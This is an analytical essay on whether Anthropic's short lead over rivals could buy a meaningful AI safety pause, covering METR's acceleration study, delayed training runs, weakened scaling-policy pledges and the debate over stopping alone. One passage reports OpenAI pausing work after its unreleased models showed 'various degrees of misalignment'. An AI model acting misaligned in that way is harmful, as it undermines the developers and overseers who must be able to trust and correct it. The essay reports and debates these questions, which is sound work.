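Independent rankings suggest that CA23 is about right. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models, combines several tests into an Intelligence Index. When it published *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3* on 7 September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were level at 53 points. Claude Opus 5.5 came out 15 days later and scored 58. That five-point gap can't be converted into months, but the companies' release dates give a rough idea of how long a lead lasts. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and Mowshowitz, in *AI #194*, introduced it as the world's most powerful model. Within 17 days, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and Google had released Gemini Neon. In early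 December Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, called the new Astra the latest frontier model, though he found it a step back in many practical ways and was still mostly using Opus 5.5.

In October Amodei said Anthropic had a "several-month model lead" earlier in the year, when it was holding back Mythos. If he was right and CA23 is right about the current lead, most of the earlier lead disappeared within a year, partly because Anthropic chose to use it up.

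These comparisons cover only public models. METR learned of three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Other companies have unreleased models too, and no outsider has compared them. The lead that matters for a pause is between the best internal systems. Anthropic's lead there could be a few months longer than its public lead, or OpenAI could be ahead.

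Index scores may also understate Anthropic's position. METR found that progress looked slower when its calculation included every developer's models. It suggested that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. If the second explanation is true, Anthropic is further ahead in real work than its scores indicate.

If several companies paused together, the lead would be longer, because it would be measured against the nearest developer that refused to join. Alexander's plan assumes something like this. But when Amodei announced a delay on 30 November, OpenAI did not match it. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded within hours by instead proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence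 could become. Those limits would give Anthropic no extra time now.

### How quickly the ground moves

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed about 15 employees, and examined data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

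METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. The scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

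That figure depends a good deal on the analyst's choices. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times under other reasonable choices, and 1.4 times when METR included the models of all developers. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives two more reasons for caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make current progress look fast by comparison.

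METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain it. Researchers use Claude mainly as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. In an informal poll, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence, since a person can work much faster without the company as a whole speeding up as much.

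Anthropic measures the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads under human supervision. That share rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August, though Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Benjamin Todd extrapolated the company's data and got near-full automation by the end of 2027. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Todd's extrapolation rests on few data points, so it could be far off.

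Faster progress can shorten the time a lead provides, even if the gap in capability stays the same. Suppose a rival today has the capability that Anthropic had three months ago. If Anthropic stops and the rival moves at the speed Anthropic did, it catches up in three months. If AI has since doubled the rival's speed, it catches up in six weeks. AI could also speed up safety research, which may partly offset this effect. But METR measured well-specified tasks, and alignment has fewer of those than capabilities research does, so it may speed up less.

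Faster progress also brings the dangerous moment closer. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from METR's estimates that AI is speeding up progress 1.7 times, which is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the scenario members of their group published in 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress of the group, had put a 50 per cent chance on full automation of AI research before 2029. After METR's study, they all forecast that it would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. Mowshowitz thinks many people have changed their forecasts too much, but he still sees a real risk of passing the point of no return that year. If the group is right, Anthropic has about a year to build a longer lead. METR's study gives no reason to think Anthropic is pulling ahead of its rivals, because the study covered only one company.

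### What a delay buys

On 30 November Amodei announced two delays. Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The other delay is the 14-day wait, which he calls an experiment, before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to make later ones more capable.

The AI Futures Project has modelled both delays and the 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require. Its figures are medians from wide distributions.

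| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| A 14-day wait before using each new model for capabilities research, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days on the same terms | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| One pretraining run postponed by six weeks | 2 to 3 days, for dangerous capabilities in general | No separate figure |

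The six-week delay has a much smaller effect than the two-week one because it happens only once and research continues during it. Anthropic's researchers can still use the models they have to design better algorithms and training methods, and the company acknowledges that smaller-scale research has not stopped. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

A waiting period slows the feedback loop because researchers are always working with models two weeks older than the best ones. This causes no delay if the newest model speeds up research no more than the one before, and the delay grows the faster AI's help improves. The total delay is roughly the length of the wait multiplied by the natural logarithm of how many times faster research becomes between the start of the rule and the milestone. If research becomes 2.7 times faster, the delay is one waiting period, and if it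 becomes 7.4 times faster, the delay is two. This is a simplification and not the AI Futures Project's method, but it gives about the same proportions as the table.

The modelled figures for the 60- to 90-day rule are also generous, because the group applied the rule to every small improvement in a model. Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company could release a series of modest upgrades without waiting. The figures for the 14-day wait assume that the policy continues throughout the takeoff, but Anthropic has committed only to an experiment.

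A waiting period that applies to every company slows the whole field, but if only Anthropic waits, it loses some of its lead. If CA23's estimate of less than a month and the AI Futures Project's medians are right, a 14-day wait by Anthropic alone would use up at least half of its lead by the time AI research is fully automated. By the time AI can do nearly all white-collar work, Anthropic would be level with its rivals or behind them. This is the best argument for Amodei's view that the law should require the waiting period.

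Postponing a training run by six weeks may delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days and still allow six weeks of safety work before the next model exists. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers who had worked on capabilities have already moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 other employees are moving. Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated computers and has fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Better security also protects the lead, because anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, no longer has to catch up.

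This fits Amodei's view of alignment, which is that safety mostly needs careful work of known kinds. It helps little if the work needs many years, as Lifland thinks. CA23's month would be nearly worthless on Lifland's view and only a small part of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz quotes Calvin as saying that the third version of the RSP "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop". Anthropic instead relies on published plans for improving safety and on regular risk reports.

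Anthropic argues that pausing alone would not make the world safer while competitors press on. This is a serious argument for a company that is level with its rivals or behind them. If it stops, a less careful company builds the same model a few weeks later, and the company that paused loses its place without making the world safer. The argument is much weaker for a company several months ahead, which can stop for a while and still be first.

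Anthropic seems to have drawn that distinction. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Its willingness to pause now openly depends on the length of its lead, so the first and third estimates are not independent. If the lead is under a month, Anthropic could continue under its own reasoning. A defender can call this honest, because a company that admits it would not pause alone misleads nobody. But for the people who supported Anthropic because they expected it to stop at the dangerous moment, the promise is now conditional, and the company decides whether its lead is significant.

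Anthropic had also dropped part of an earlier promise. In September 2023 it committed to defining the fourth of its AI Safety Levels, the tiers of precaution in the RSP, by the time its models reached the third. When Claude Opus 4 reached the third in May 2025, the company had set capability thresholds for the fourth but not the detailed warning-sign tests that the first policy promised. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Anthropic called the 2023 policy outdated and said it had changed the system in October 2024. The change appeared in a public marked-up copy of the policy but not in the main list of revisions.

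Both cases show that Anthropic changes its rules as those rules come closer to binding it, though neither proves that it would refuse to pause. A written rule is therefore weaker evidence of whether Anthropic would pause than the company's other behaviour.

### Recognising the moment

To use a lead at the dangerous moment, a company also has to admit that the moment has come. Anthropic's current RSP, which took effect in July 2026, includes a test for this. AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress under the test if Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI was contributing much, and if AI's part in the research, rather than more computing power, is a plausible cause.

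Anthropic reported publicly in August that AI had sped up its research by a factor of less than two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report that METR read. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall speed-up had already exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

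In its share prospectus Anthropic then warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra thinks it already has (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). She works at METR but had no part in the study and saw only the public version. She is probably right if the threshold means what it appears to mean, since METR's central estimate is about two and it attributes most of the acceleration to AI. Anthropic could answer that 1.9 is less than two, or that the years METR used as a baseline were slower than the fastest earlier rate. Both readings are reasonable because the estimate is so uncertain. A company that wanted an excuse to continue would have one, as it would with almost any threshold that depends on an estimate.

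Anthropic has measured this poorly before. METR (2026) rejected the argument in the company's February report that automated research posed very low risk, partly because the argument relied on a staff survey. The survey had a small sample and coarse questions, and METR's earlier research had shown that people are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially well before automating all of it, which seems to have happened.

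To its credit, Anthropic gave METR sensitive data, including the scores of unreleased models, and the public learned from the result that the company was moving faster than it had said. But Anthropic could redact anything, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, said in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and would risk giving others a "roadmap" to go faster. That is a good reason to withhold the details if you want a careful company to keep its lead, but withholding them also prevents outsiders from checking whether Anthropic has reached the point at which it ought to use that lead.

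### The delays it has accepted

The best evidence that Anthropic would use a lead for safety is that it delayed Mythos for four months. In April it gave the model to cybersecurity companies through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair critical software before anyone else had a model as good at breaking it. Mowshowitz says in *AI #163* that Mythos had found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser, and that Anthropic could have used it to break into almost anything.

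Anthropic therefore used part of a real lead for safety, and the delay had a definite benefit. How much money it gave up is harder to judge. Its annual recurring revenue rose from $9 billion at the start of the year to $30 billion by early April, while its best model was unavailable to most customers. Revenue might have grown even faster with Mythos on sale, but a company growing at that rate can afford to wait. The danger was also unusually easy to see, because the model found holes in every browser, and software companies know how to patch holes. Alexander's plan requires a company to stop because of ambiguous signs of misalignment, with no list of repairs to work through.

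The six-week delay is closer to that case, since Amodei says no incident caused it. Anthropic wanted stronger protection for its weights and better alignment, and it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Sceptics doubt how much it gave up. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the training start, so the only evidence for either is the company's own documents. Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, which is a good reason to believe Anthropic did postpone something. Meanwhile, Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 within two months of Amodei's first call for a slower pace, though it is holding some newer models back from general release until it has better filters against misuse.

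The 14-day wait has a similar weakness. Alignment, security and safety work are exempt, and Anthropic decides which research counts as safety research. An experiment that improves a model's honesty may also make the model more useful. An embedded evaluator with employee-like access could check how Anthropic classifies its research, so METR's new position inside the company may matter more to this rule than the length of the wait.

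Anthropic accepted a delay of about four months when Amodei thought it was several months ahead, and a six-week delay to one training run when its lead was probably shorter. These are only two cases, but they fit the policy Semafor described, in which the company slows down more when its lead is longer.

### Investors, suppliers and rivals

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. The company raised $81.3 billion, the largest listing in history, and new shareholders usually want growth. On the morning that the delay became news, the shares rose by about 7 per cent. An index provider was adding Anthropic to its global indexes that day, which forced funds to buy the shares, so nobody can say how much of the rise came from Amodei's essay. Still, it is hard to argue that investors punished the company for the six-week delay.

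Investors might react differently to a six-month pause. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and cost it revenue. Critics can read this as proof that the company now counts safety as a business risk. The warning may also make a pause easier, because investors who bought shares after reading it will find it harder to claim that Anthropic misled them. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic can also put its stated purpose ahead of some profit. These facts make a pause legally defensible, but it would still be expensive.

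Much of the cost comes from contracts for computing power. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, calculate from the amended prospectus that Anthropic's long-term commitments come to $5.2 billion for the last quarter of 2026, $29.2 billion for 2027 and $44.4 billion for 2028. Another $213.8 billion is in contracts that depend on other companies' financing and approvals or that either side can end. Anthropic also buys capacity from SpaceX, at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all of it. Either company can end those agreements on 90 days' notice from early 2027. SpaceX owns a rival AI developer, so a competitor could take away some of the computing power that Anthropic's lead depends on.

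Anthropic has to pay those bills whether or not it trains a new model, but it can still earn the money during a pause in training. It can use the idle computers to serve customers with the models it has already released. That is why Irving's version of a unilateral pause moves staff to products as well as to alignment. The main loss would come from customers leaving for a rival whose models had overtaken Claude. With OpenAI and Google a few weeks behind, customers could start leaving almost at once, so close competition makes a lead more expensive to use as well as shorter.

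Apart from what investors want, Anthropic has its own reason to keep a lead. If it believes, as someone at Anthropic said after the White House Accord, that "you can't do safety from second place", then giving up the lead also means giving up the influence that Amodei thinks comes with it. He could resolve the conflict by deciding in advance how much of the lead Anthropic would give up, and on what evidence, and letting METR check that it did. The RSP used to come closer to this than it does now.

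## Working out what would happen if Anthropic stopped

Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause because it expected competitors to carry on. It gave a similar reason when it called for a coordinated pause mechanism, saying, according to an account from Fudan University in Shanghai, that one laboratory pausing alone would accomplish much less because it would fall behind without making the world safer. The chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence have also signed a joint statement, reproduced in the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, that describes every company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

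These claims are about replaceability, meaning the extent to which others would do the same thing as soon and as well if Anthropic did not. That extent depends on whether we imagine that Anthropic never existed, that it closes today, or that it pauses on stated conditions and keeps the rest of its business running.

| | Nobody founds Anthropic | Anthropic closes today | Anthropic pauses on conditions |
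|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Most of the founding team stays at OpenAI | Many join rivals, and some leave the industry | They stay and move to alignment and products |
| Money | Amazon and Google back other developers or their own models | Customers' spending goes to rivals | Revenue continues, at least at first |
| Computing power | Suppliers sell it to other developers | Suppliers resell it or use it themselves | Anthropic keeps it for customers and safety research |
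| Customers | They buy from OpenAI, Google and others | They switch within weeks | They leave gradually as rivals' models pull ahead |
| Same capability elsewhere | Probably some months later than it really came | Almost at once | Almost at once, but Anthropic can resume |

### Whether Anthropic sped up the field

The critics' case starts before Anthropic existed. In January 2020, researchers at OpenAI published scaling laws showing that language models improve predictably with more parameters, data and computing power. GPT-3 followed in May with 175 billion parameters, about ten times as many as the largest comparable model before it. Amodei was the senior author of both papers, and several of his future co-founders worked on them. Critics say this work made ChatGPT possible and so led to the commercial race that began in late 2022. They also say the researchers' stated worries about AI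 made no visible difference to what they built.

The usual reply is that others would have built a model like GPT-3 about as soon. By the end of 2021, Huawei, AI21 Labs and DeepMind had all announced larger language models. Those announcements show that other companies could build such models. But all three came after GPT-3, so we can't tell from them whether the companies would have tried so early without OpenAI's example.

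Some defenders think an early start made AI safer. Developers had fewer and worse chips in 2020 than they would have had later, so models improved in steps that people could study. If scaling had started in 2025, they argue, developers could have rushed through all those steps. Critics answer that the race led Nvidia and its suppliers to invest more in chips, so those chips would not have been available without it. Both effects are real, and nobody has a good estimate of either. Which matters more depends partly on what alignment researchers need. If they need strong models to make progress, they benefit from approaching dangerous systems gradually. If they mainly need years of thought, losing a year in 2020 was as bad as losing one now.

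GPT-3 would exist even if Anthropic's founders had never left OpenAI, so it counts against them but not against their decision to start Anthropic. The company itself showed restraint at first. Anthropic's *Core views* says it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research. Holding Claude back delayed the arrival of capable chatbots by about half a year at most, because OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Anthropic released Claude the following March.

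The critics have a better case on coding. In February 2025 Anthropic launched Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs on a developer's computer. OpenAI released a similar tool in April and Google did in June. If Anthropic set off that competition, it sped up progress on the skill that does most to accelerate AI research. But GitHub had been selling a coding assistant built on an OpenAI model since 2022, and OpenAI and Google were probably already working on similar tools, since they released theirs only two and four months after Claude Code. Anthropic probably brought good coding agents forward by months rather than years.

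It is harder to guess what the founders would have done if they had stayed at OpenAI. They would have made it stronger, and more people inside it would have worried about safety. The only available test is their time there before 2021, when they helped build GPT-3. That is some evidence that they would have sped OpenAI up more than they held it back. If so, their leaving sped up the field less than a simple count of competitors suggests.

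### Closing the company today

Rivals could very quickly replace most of what Anthropic sells. Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*, on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, that GPT-6.2 Astra matched Claude Fable on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Businesses that use Claude for coding would have to test another model and rewrite some of their software, which would be inconvenient but wouldn't prevent them from switching.

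The computing power that Anthropic has contracted for would also remain if the company closed. Amazon, Google and the other suppliers would still own the chips and would look for buyers, and the most likely buyers are Anthropic's rivals. SpaceX could give its share to its own AI laboratory. Many of Anthropic's researchers would take what they know about speeding up research with AI to whoever hired them. Anthropic considers that knowledge valuable enough to keep out of METR's public report.

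If Anthropic closed, the field would therefore slow by less than one might expect from losing a leading company. At first, the best models would be a few weeks behind where they would have been, and with one fewer competitor, companies would feel slightly less pressure to release quickly. But the remaining companies would have more money, chips and talent. The loss to safety research would probably be larger. Anthropic's alignment teams depend on its models and computing power, and a rival that hired half of the researchers might give them less access to both.

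The LessWrong discussion *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* contains a good reply to this. A participant asks whether anyone really believes that Anthropic will solve alignment in time while whoever overtakes it will not. If solving alignment only takes a clever enough AI, the next leader will have one too. If it takes much more than that, Anthropic will probably fail as well. Losing Anthropic therefore matters only in cases where alignment is possible but a company has to be unusually careful to achieve it. Amodei thinks those cases are the likely ones, since he says the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI. Someone who thinks they are rare should not much mind if Anthropic closes, but should not expect closing it to make AI much safer either, unless the closure changes what governments or other companies do.

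### How far behind the Chinese and open-weight developers are

If Anthropic alone stopped, Chinese developers would hardly matter, because American rivals are much closer to Anthropic in capability. They would matter a great deal if the American companies stopped together. The length of the pause would then depend on how far behind the best developer outside the agreement was.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. In October 2025, it estimated that open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to run, were only about three months behind the best closed models. The two estimates are hard to reconcile, because many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. The difference probably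 comes from the method, so three to seven months is only a rough range.

Both estimates also predate most of the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic. If AI has sped up American research more than Chinese research, the gap has grown. If Chinese developers now get the same help from AI, they could cover seven months of past American progress in three or four.

Developers who are behind can see which approaches worked and can train on the answers of stronger models, a practice known as distillation. If American developers paused, Chinese developers who caught up would have no stronger models to copy, and would have to find the next steps themselves with fewer advanced chips. It would therefore probably take a Chinese developer somewhat longer than the length of the American lead to get clearly ahead, though nobody has tested this. Up to January 2026, no Chinese model had led Epoch's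 index.

Even on a generous reading, the time falls well short of the many years that Lifland thinks alignment needs. The extra year or two that Amodei hopes for would use up all of it and probably more. If America slowed down without China, it would also have less time left to pause when systems become more dangerous. This is the best reason for an American who fears both misalignment and China to put off a pause. Lifland has both fears but would still pause now, because he thinks a pause would help bring China into negotiations.

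Open-weight models raise a separate problem. A company can withdraw a dangerous model from its customers, as Anthropic did in June when the government made it suspend its most advanced models, but nobody can withdraw weights that thousands of people have downloaded. For misuse such as hacking, defenders therefore have roughly as long to prepare as open-weight models take to catch up with the best closed ones. Anthropic kept Mythos from general release for four months, which is about as long as Epoch estimates that lag to be.

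### Alexander's case against stopping alone

Alexander's *Against SURA* set off the dispute over stopping alone in autumn 2026. He defines "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" by three demands, which Mowshowitz quotes:

1. AI companies that take alignment seriously must stop, whether or not they expect the race to go on without them.
2. Employees who take it seriously should quit, whether they work on capabilities or alignment, and even if they think their company is better than its competitors.
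3. Countries that take it seriously, such as a future United States, should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if China keeps racing.

Alexander objects that this offers "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway". He divides the alternatives into Plan A, which covers every plan that works for a global pause, and Plan C, which is everything else. In the good version of Plan C, the safety-minded companies share a lead and use it to work on alignment. He wants Plan A but thinks it will probably fail, so he expects many of the good outcomes to come through Plan C. Plan A needs public awareness, informed politicians and technology for checking that nobody cheats, while Plan C needs companies full of people who care about alignment. If those people quit and the better companies stop, the world gives up Plan C to improve the odds of Plan A. Alexander also thinks that unilateral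 stopping hurts the chances of Plan A.

The argument depends on how well the fallback, Plan C, works. In an example with invented numbers, a global pause has a 20 per cent chance of happening, and people survive 95 per cent of the time if it does. If it doesn't, Plan C works 70 per cent of the time. The overall chance of survival is then 75 per cent, about three-quarters of which comes from Plan C. If a wave of unilateral stopping raised the chance of a global pause to 25 per cent but cut Plan C's success rate by a tenth, to 63 per cent, overall survival would fall to 71 per cent. But if Plan C worked only 10 per cent of the time to begin with, the same wave would raise survival from 27 to about 30 per cent.

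By Mowshowitz's account, Alexander himself grants that the strategy makes sense to someone who thinks alignment is nearly hopeless, at least under Plan C. He also lists other reasons for it, including that racing is wrong whatever the consequences, that it uses up valuable time, and that resignations help the campaign for a pause.

### A pause that ends if nobody follows

Irving replied on 3 November that Alexander was attacking a strawman and had admitted it late in his post. In Irving's plan, a frontier company stops capability research, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes training if no other company follows. It could stop only its large training runs, or its smaller experiments as well. The company defines the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with competitors, and offers to adapt the definition as others join.

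Most of Alexander's objection doesn't apply to this version. The careful company still exists, still employs its alignment researchers and can still take part in Plan C. It also keeps its chips out of rivals' hands, which it couldn't do if it closed. But after a three-month pause, a company with a lead of a few weeks would be a couple of months behind, and it would have to catch up while AI was speeding up its rivals' research.

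A participant in the LessWrong discussion of an Anthropic pause calls it an irreversible, one-time move with a very low chance of spreading. "Irreversible" is too strong, since every Claude model was behind GPT-4 in 2023 and Anthropic caught up. But the company could probably use a pause to attract the world's attention only once, because if the first pause failed, a second would look like a habit.

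Stopping can lower total risk even if the chance that it spreads to other companies is low. In the invented example from the start of the debate over total risk, four companies are equally likely to reach superintelligence first. The chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent if Anthropic gets there first and 30 per cent if any of its three rivals does, so total risk is 27.5 per cent. Suppose a general halt would cut that to 5 per cent. If Anthropic closes and nobody follows, the risk rises to 30 per cent, so closing lowers total risk only if it has more than a 10 per cent chance of bringing about the halt. Now suppose Anthropic instead tries a conditional pause, and that failure would lower its chance of being first from 25 to 15 per cent. The risk would then rise only to 28.5 per cent, so the pause lowers total risk if it has more than about a 4 per cent chance of bringing about the halt.

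We can only guess whether a pause has even that chance. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its work, and Altman said its unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic responded by arguing that its own guardrails prevent the misbehaviour that might require such a pause. Neither company stopped altogether. When Anthropic postponed a training run in November, OpenAI did not match it. These precedents are discouraging, but they are weak evidence because both measures were small and neither company had said it would resume unless its rival joined.

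If OpenAI knows that Anthropic will resume after three months, it can wait out the pause. The pause would then have to influence people who do not gain from waiting, such as employees, customers and governments. Some defenders of the idea think a competent pause would come after Anthropic had tried every internal fix. The company would then focus on explaining that neither it nor OpenAI can build the next model safely. That would be far more alarming than the November delay, which Amodei said no incident had caused.

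Customers would have less reason to leave during a pause than opponents often assume. In Alexander's Astral Codex Ten dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, the supporter of a pause explains that only the training of new AIs would slow down, and people would keep using the existing ones. The opponent keeps arguing against a unilateral pause, which the supporter never proposed. *Some thoughts on what would make me endorse an AGI lab* also separates frontier research from applications and sales, and suggests that other companies might find pausing more palatable if one company paused its research but kept selling. It warns that work on narrow products can still produce pieces of more general AI, so deciding which work is safe to continue would take research.

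Anthropic's revenue has depended on frequent new models. A participant in the LessWrong discussion notes that one could have predicted that Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon would not hurt its revenue. It is harder to predict the same of a company that stops improving its models.

### Promising to pause if others do

Campaigners often ask for less than Irving does. StopTheRace wants each company to promise to pause if every other major laboratory does. Alexander called that reasonable in Astral Codex Ten, though he thought it so unlikely to happen that protests for it would mostly raise awareness. Such a promise looks easier to get than a unilateral pause, because any company willing to stop alone should also be willing to stop with the others, and many more would agree to stop only if the others did.

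Irving thinks this gets the game theory wrong. A company that pauses alone is deciding what its own staff do, but a company that promises to pause when others do is committing to act later on ambiguous evidence about its competitors, and companies seldom act on such evidence.

If Anthropic had promised to pause whenever OpenAI did, it would have had to decide in August whether a halt to some of OpenAI's work counted. OpenAI could have continued the rest, and Anthropic could not have seen inside the company. Anthropic would also have had to judge whether Google and Meta had paused, and how much quiet research a paused company may do. The people making these judgements would have had a strong commercial reason to find the condition unmet. Anthropic already faces this difficulty with its own figures, since nobody can say for certain whether a speed-up of 1.9 has met a threshold of two.

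Irving's plan does not avoid the difficulty altogether, because Anthropic would still have to decide when to resume, and the evidence on whether others had followed would be just as ambiguous. But when the evidence was unclear, Anthropic would stay paused under his plan, whereas a company that had only promised to pause would keep training. That favours Irving's order of events if you worry more about failing to pause than about pausing by mistake.

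A conditional promise is still easy to make, and it might have some value even if its conditions are never met. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* explains that voluntary commitments to pause were supposed to create the political capital for governments to impose a minimum standard on everyone. Governments did not, and then Anthropic withdrew its commitment. The article also objects to the company's claim that it "cannot" commit alone to certain practices, and says "will not" would be more accurate. The objection to the wording is fair, because nothing physically prevents Anthropic from stopping, but it doesn't answer the argument that stopping would achieve little. The record since 2023 suggests that a written promise has very little influence on governments, and nobody yet knows what an actual pause by a leading company would do.

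### Who gets to run the fallback

Buterin objects to Plan C itself. He compares Alexander's post with a tweet by Suhail, an American technology entrepreneur. He calls the tweet openly domineering and jingoistic, and finds Alexander's tone wise and careful by comparison, but he thinks the two plans are basically the same in practice: powerful AI is dangerous, we are the good guys, and so we should build it first.

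Buterin takes his standard from Alexander's essays of the 2010s, which argued for asymmetric weapons, meaning methods that work better for people who are right. Logical debate is one, because in good conditions the truth is easier to defend. Violence is symmetric, because it works as well for bad people as for good ones. Building a lead in AI is also symmetric, because the lead helps whoever has it. Buterin thinks the AI community around San Francisco has moved from plans a large coalition could accept to plans that suit a small one.

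Plan C also has a practical problem that doesn't depend on anyone's morals. Until its last stage, it looks like an ordinary race from the outside. A Chinese developer who sees American companies widening their lead can't know that they mean to pause at the end and share a safe system, so it would be sensible for that developer to speed up. If OpenAI and Google also each believe they are the careful company, they and Anthropic will all follow Plan C at once, and none of them will have enough of a lead to pause.

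In his reply, which Pace quotes, Alexander says he favours bargains in which everyone gains. His first choice is a mutual pause, and his second is a pause that the most safety-minded companies agree among themselves. He accepts some risk that the companies will fail to agree. So Buterin is unfair if he means Alexander prefers a race, but he is right that the second choice depends on companies that have so far failed to match each other's much smaller delays. Even if they do agree, they will still need a lead over everyone outside the agreement, which they get by racing beforehand.

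Buterin rates his confidence as only medium. He also has more sympathy than most people in this debate for Chinese and other developers who publish open weights, and finds it hard to take the label "distillation attackers" seriously. Someone who thinks a Chinese lead would be a catastrophe in itself will not be persuaded by the symmetry, because they see the two sides' intentions as different.

### Stopping on the margin

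Mowshowitz accepts more of Alexander's argument than his tone suggests. He agrees that Plan C would be badly damaged if every careful company and employee stopped. He also agrees that a global pause is the best plan but probably won't happen, so many of the good outcomes would come through Plan C. He calls this Alexander's strongest point. He accepts that the world as a whole should support a global pause while preparing the fallback, but he doesn't think it's obvious that each person or company should do both. One engineer can resign without everyone else leaving, and on the margin he expects reasonable kinds of stopping to help both plans, Plan A more than Plan C.

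The marginal argument is sound in form. A community can want some people inside the companies and others outside raising the alarm, so whether one more resignation helps depends on how many people have already left and who is leaving. Losing an alignment researcher with rare skills may hurt Plan C more than losing a capabilities engineer, and a senior person who explains the decision in public raises more awareness than a junior one who leaves quietly. Alexander's second demand applies to all of them equally, which is the hardest part of SURA to defend.

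Resignations have clearly helped get the risk into the news, but no public evidence shows that one has changed a company's plans. Mowshowitz nonetheless treats it as obvious that resigning while raising the alarm works. The researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September drew attention in the same week that Amodei called for pacing, but Amodei's essay came days later and had other causes, mainly the Hugging Face attack.

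The same reasoning is harder to apply to a whole company. Anthropic is one of perhaps three companies at the frontier, so its stopping would have more than a marginal effect. Irving's conditional pause is therefore a better proposal for Anthropic than a general appeal to stop, and Mowshowitz's argument is better advice for an employee.

### Counting replacement once and not twice

Many defenders of Anthropic contradict themselves about whether others would have done the same work without it. When critics complain that the company builds ever more capable models, these defenders answer that someone else would have built them anyway. But when they credit Anthropic with safety practices that rivals later adopted, they assume that no one else would have introduced those practices.

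The evidence for the two claims is often of the same kind. OpenAI published a framework three months after Anthropic published its scaling policy, and defenders say Anthropic led the way. OpenAI released a coding agent two months after Claude Code, and defenders say it was coming anyway. If order and timing show influence, Anthropic influenced both, but if they show only that everyone was heading the same way, it influenced neither very much.

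Critics can make the reverse mistake. Some blame Anthropic's founders for the whole race that followed GPT-3, but attribute the spread of safety frameworks to pressure from regulators.

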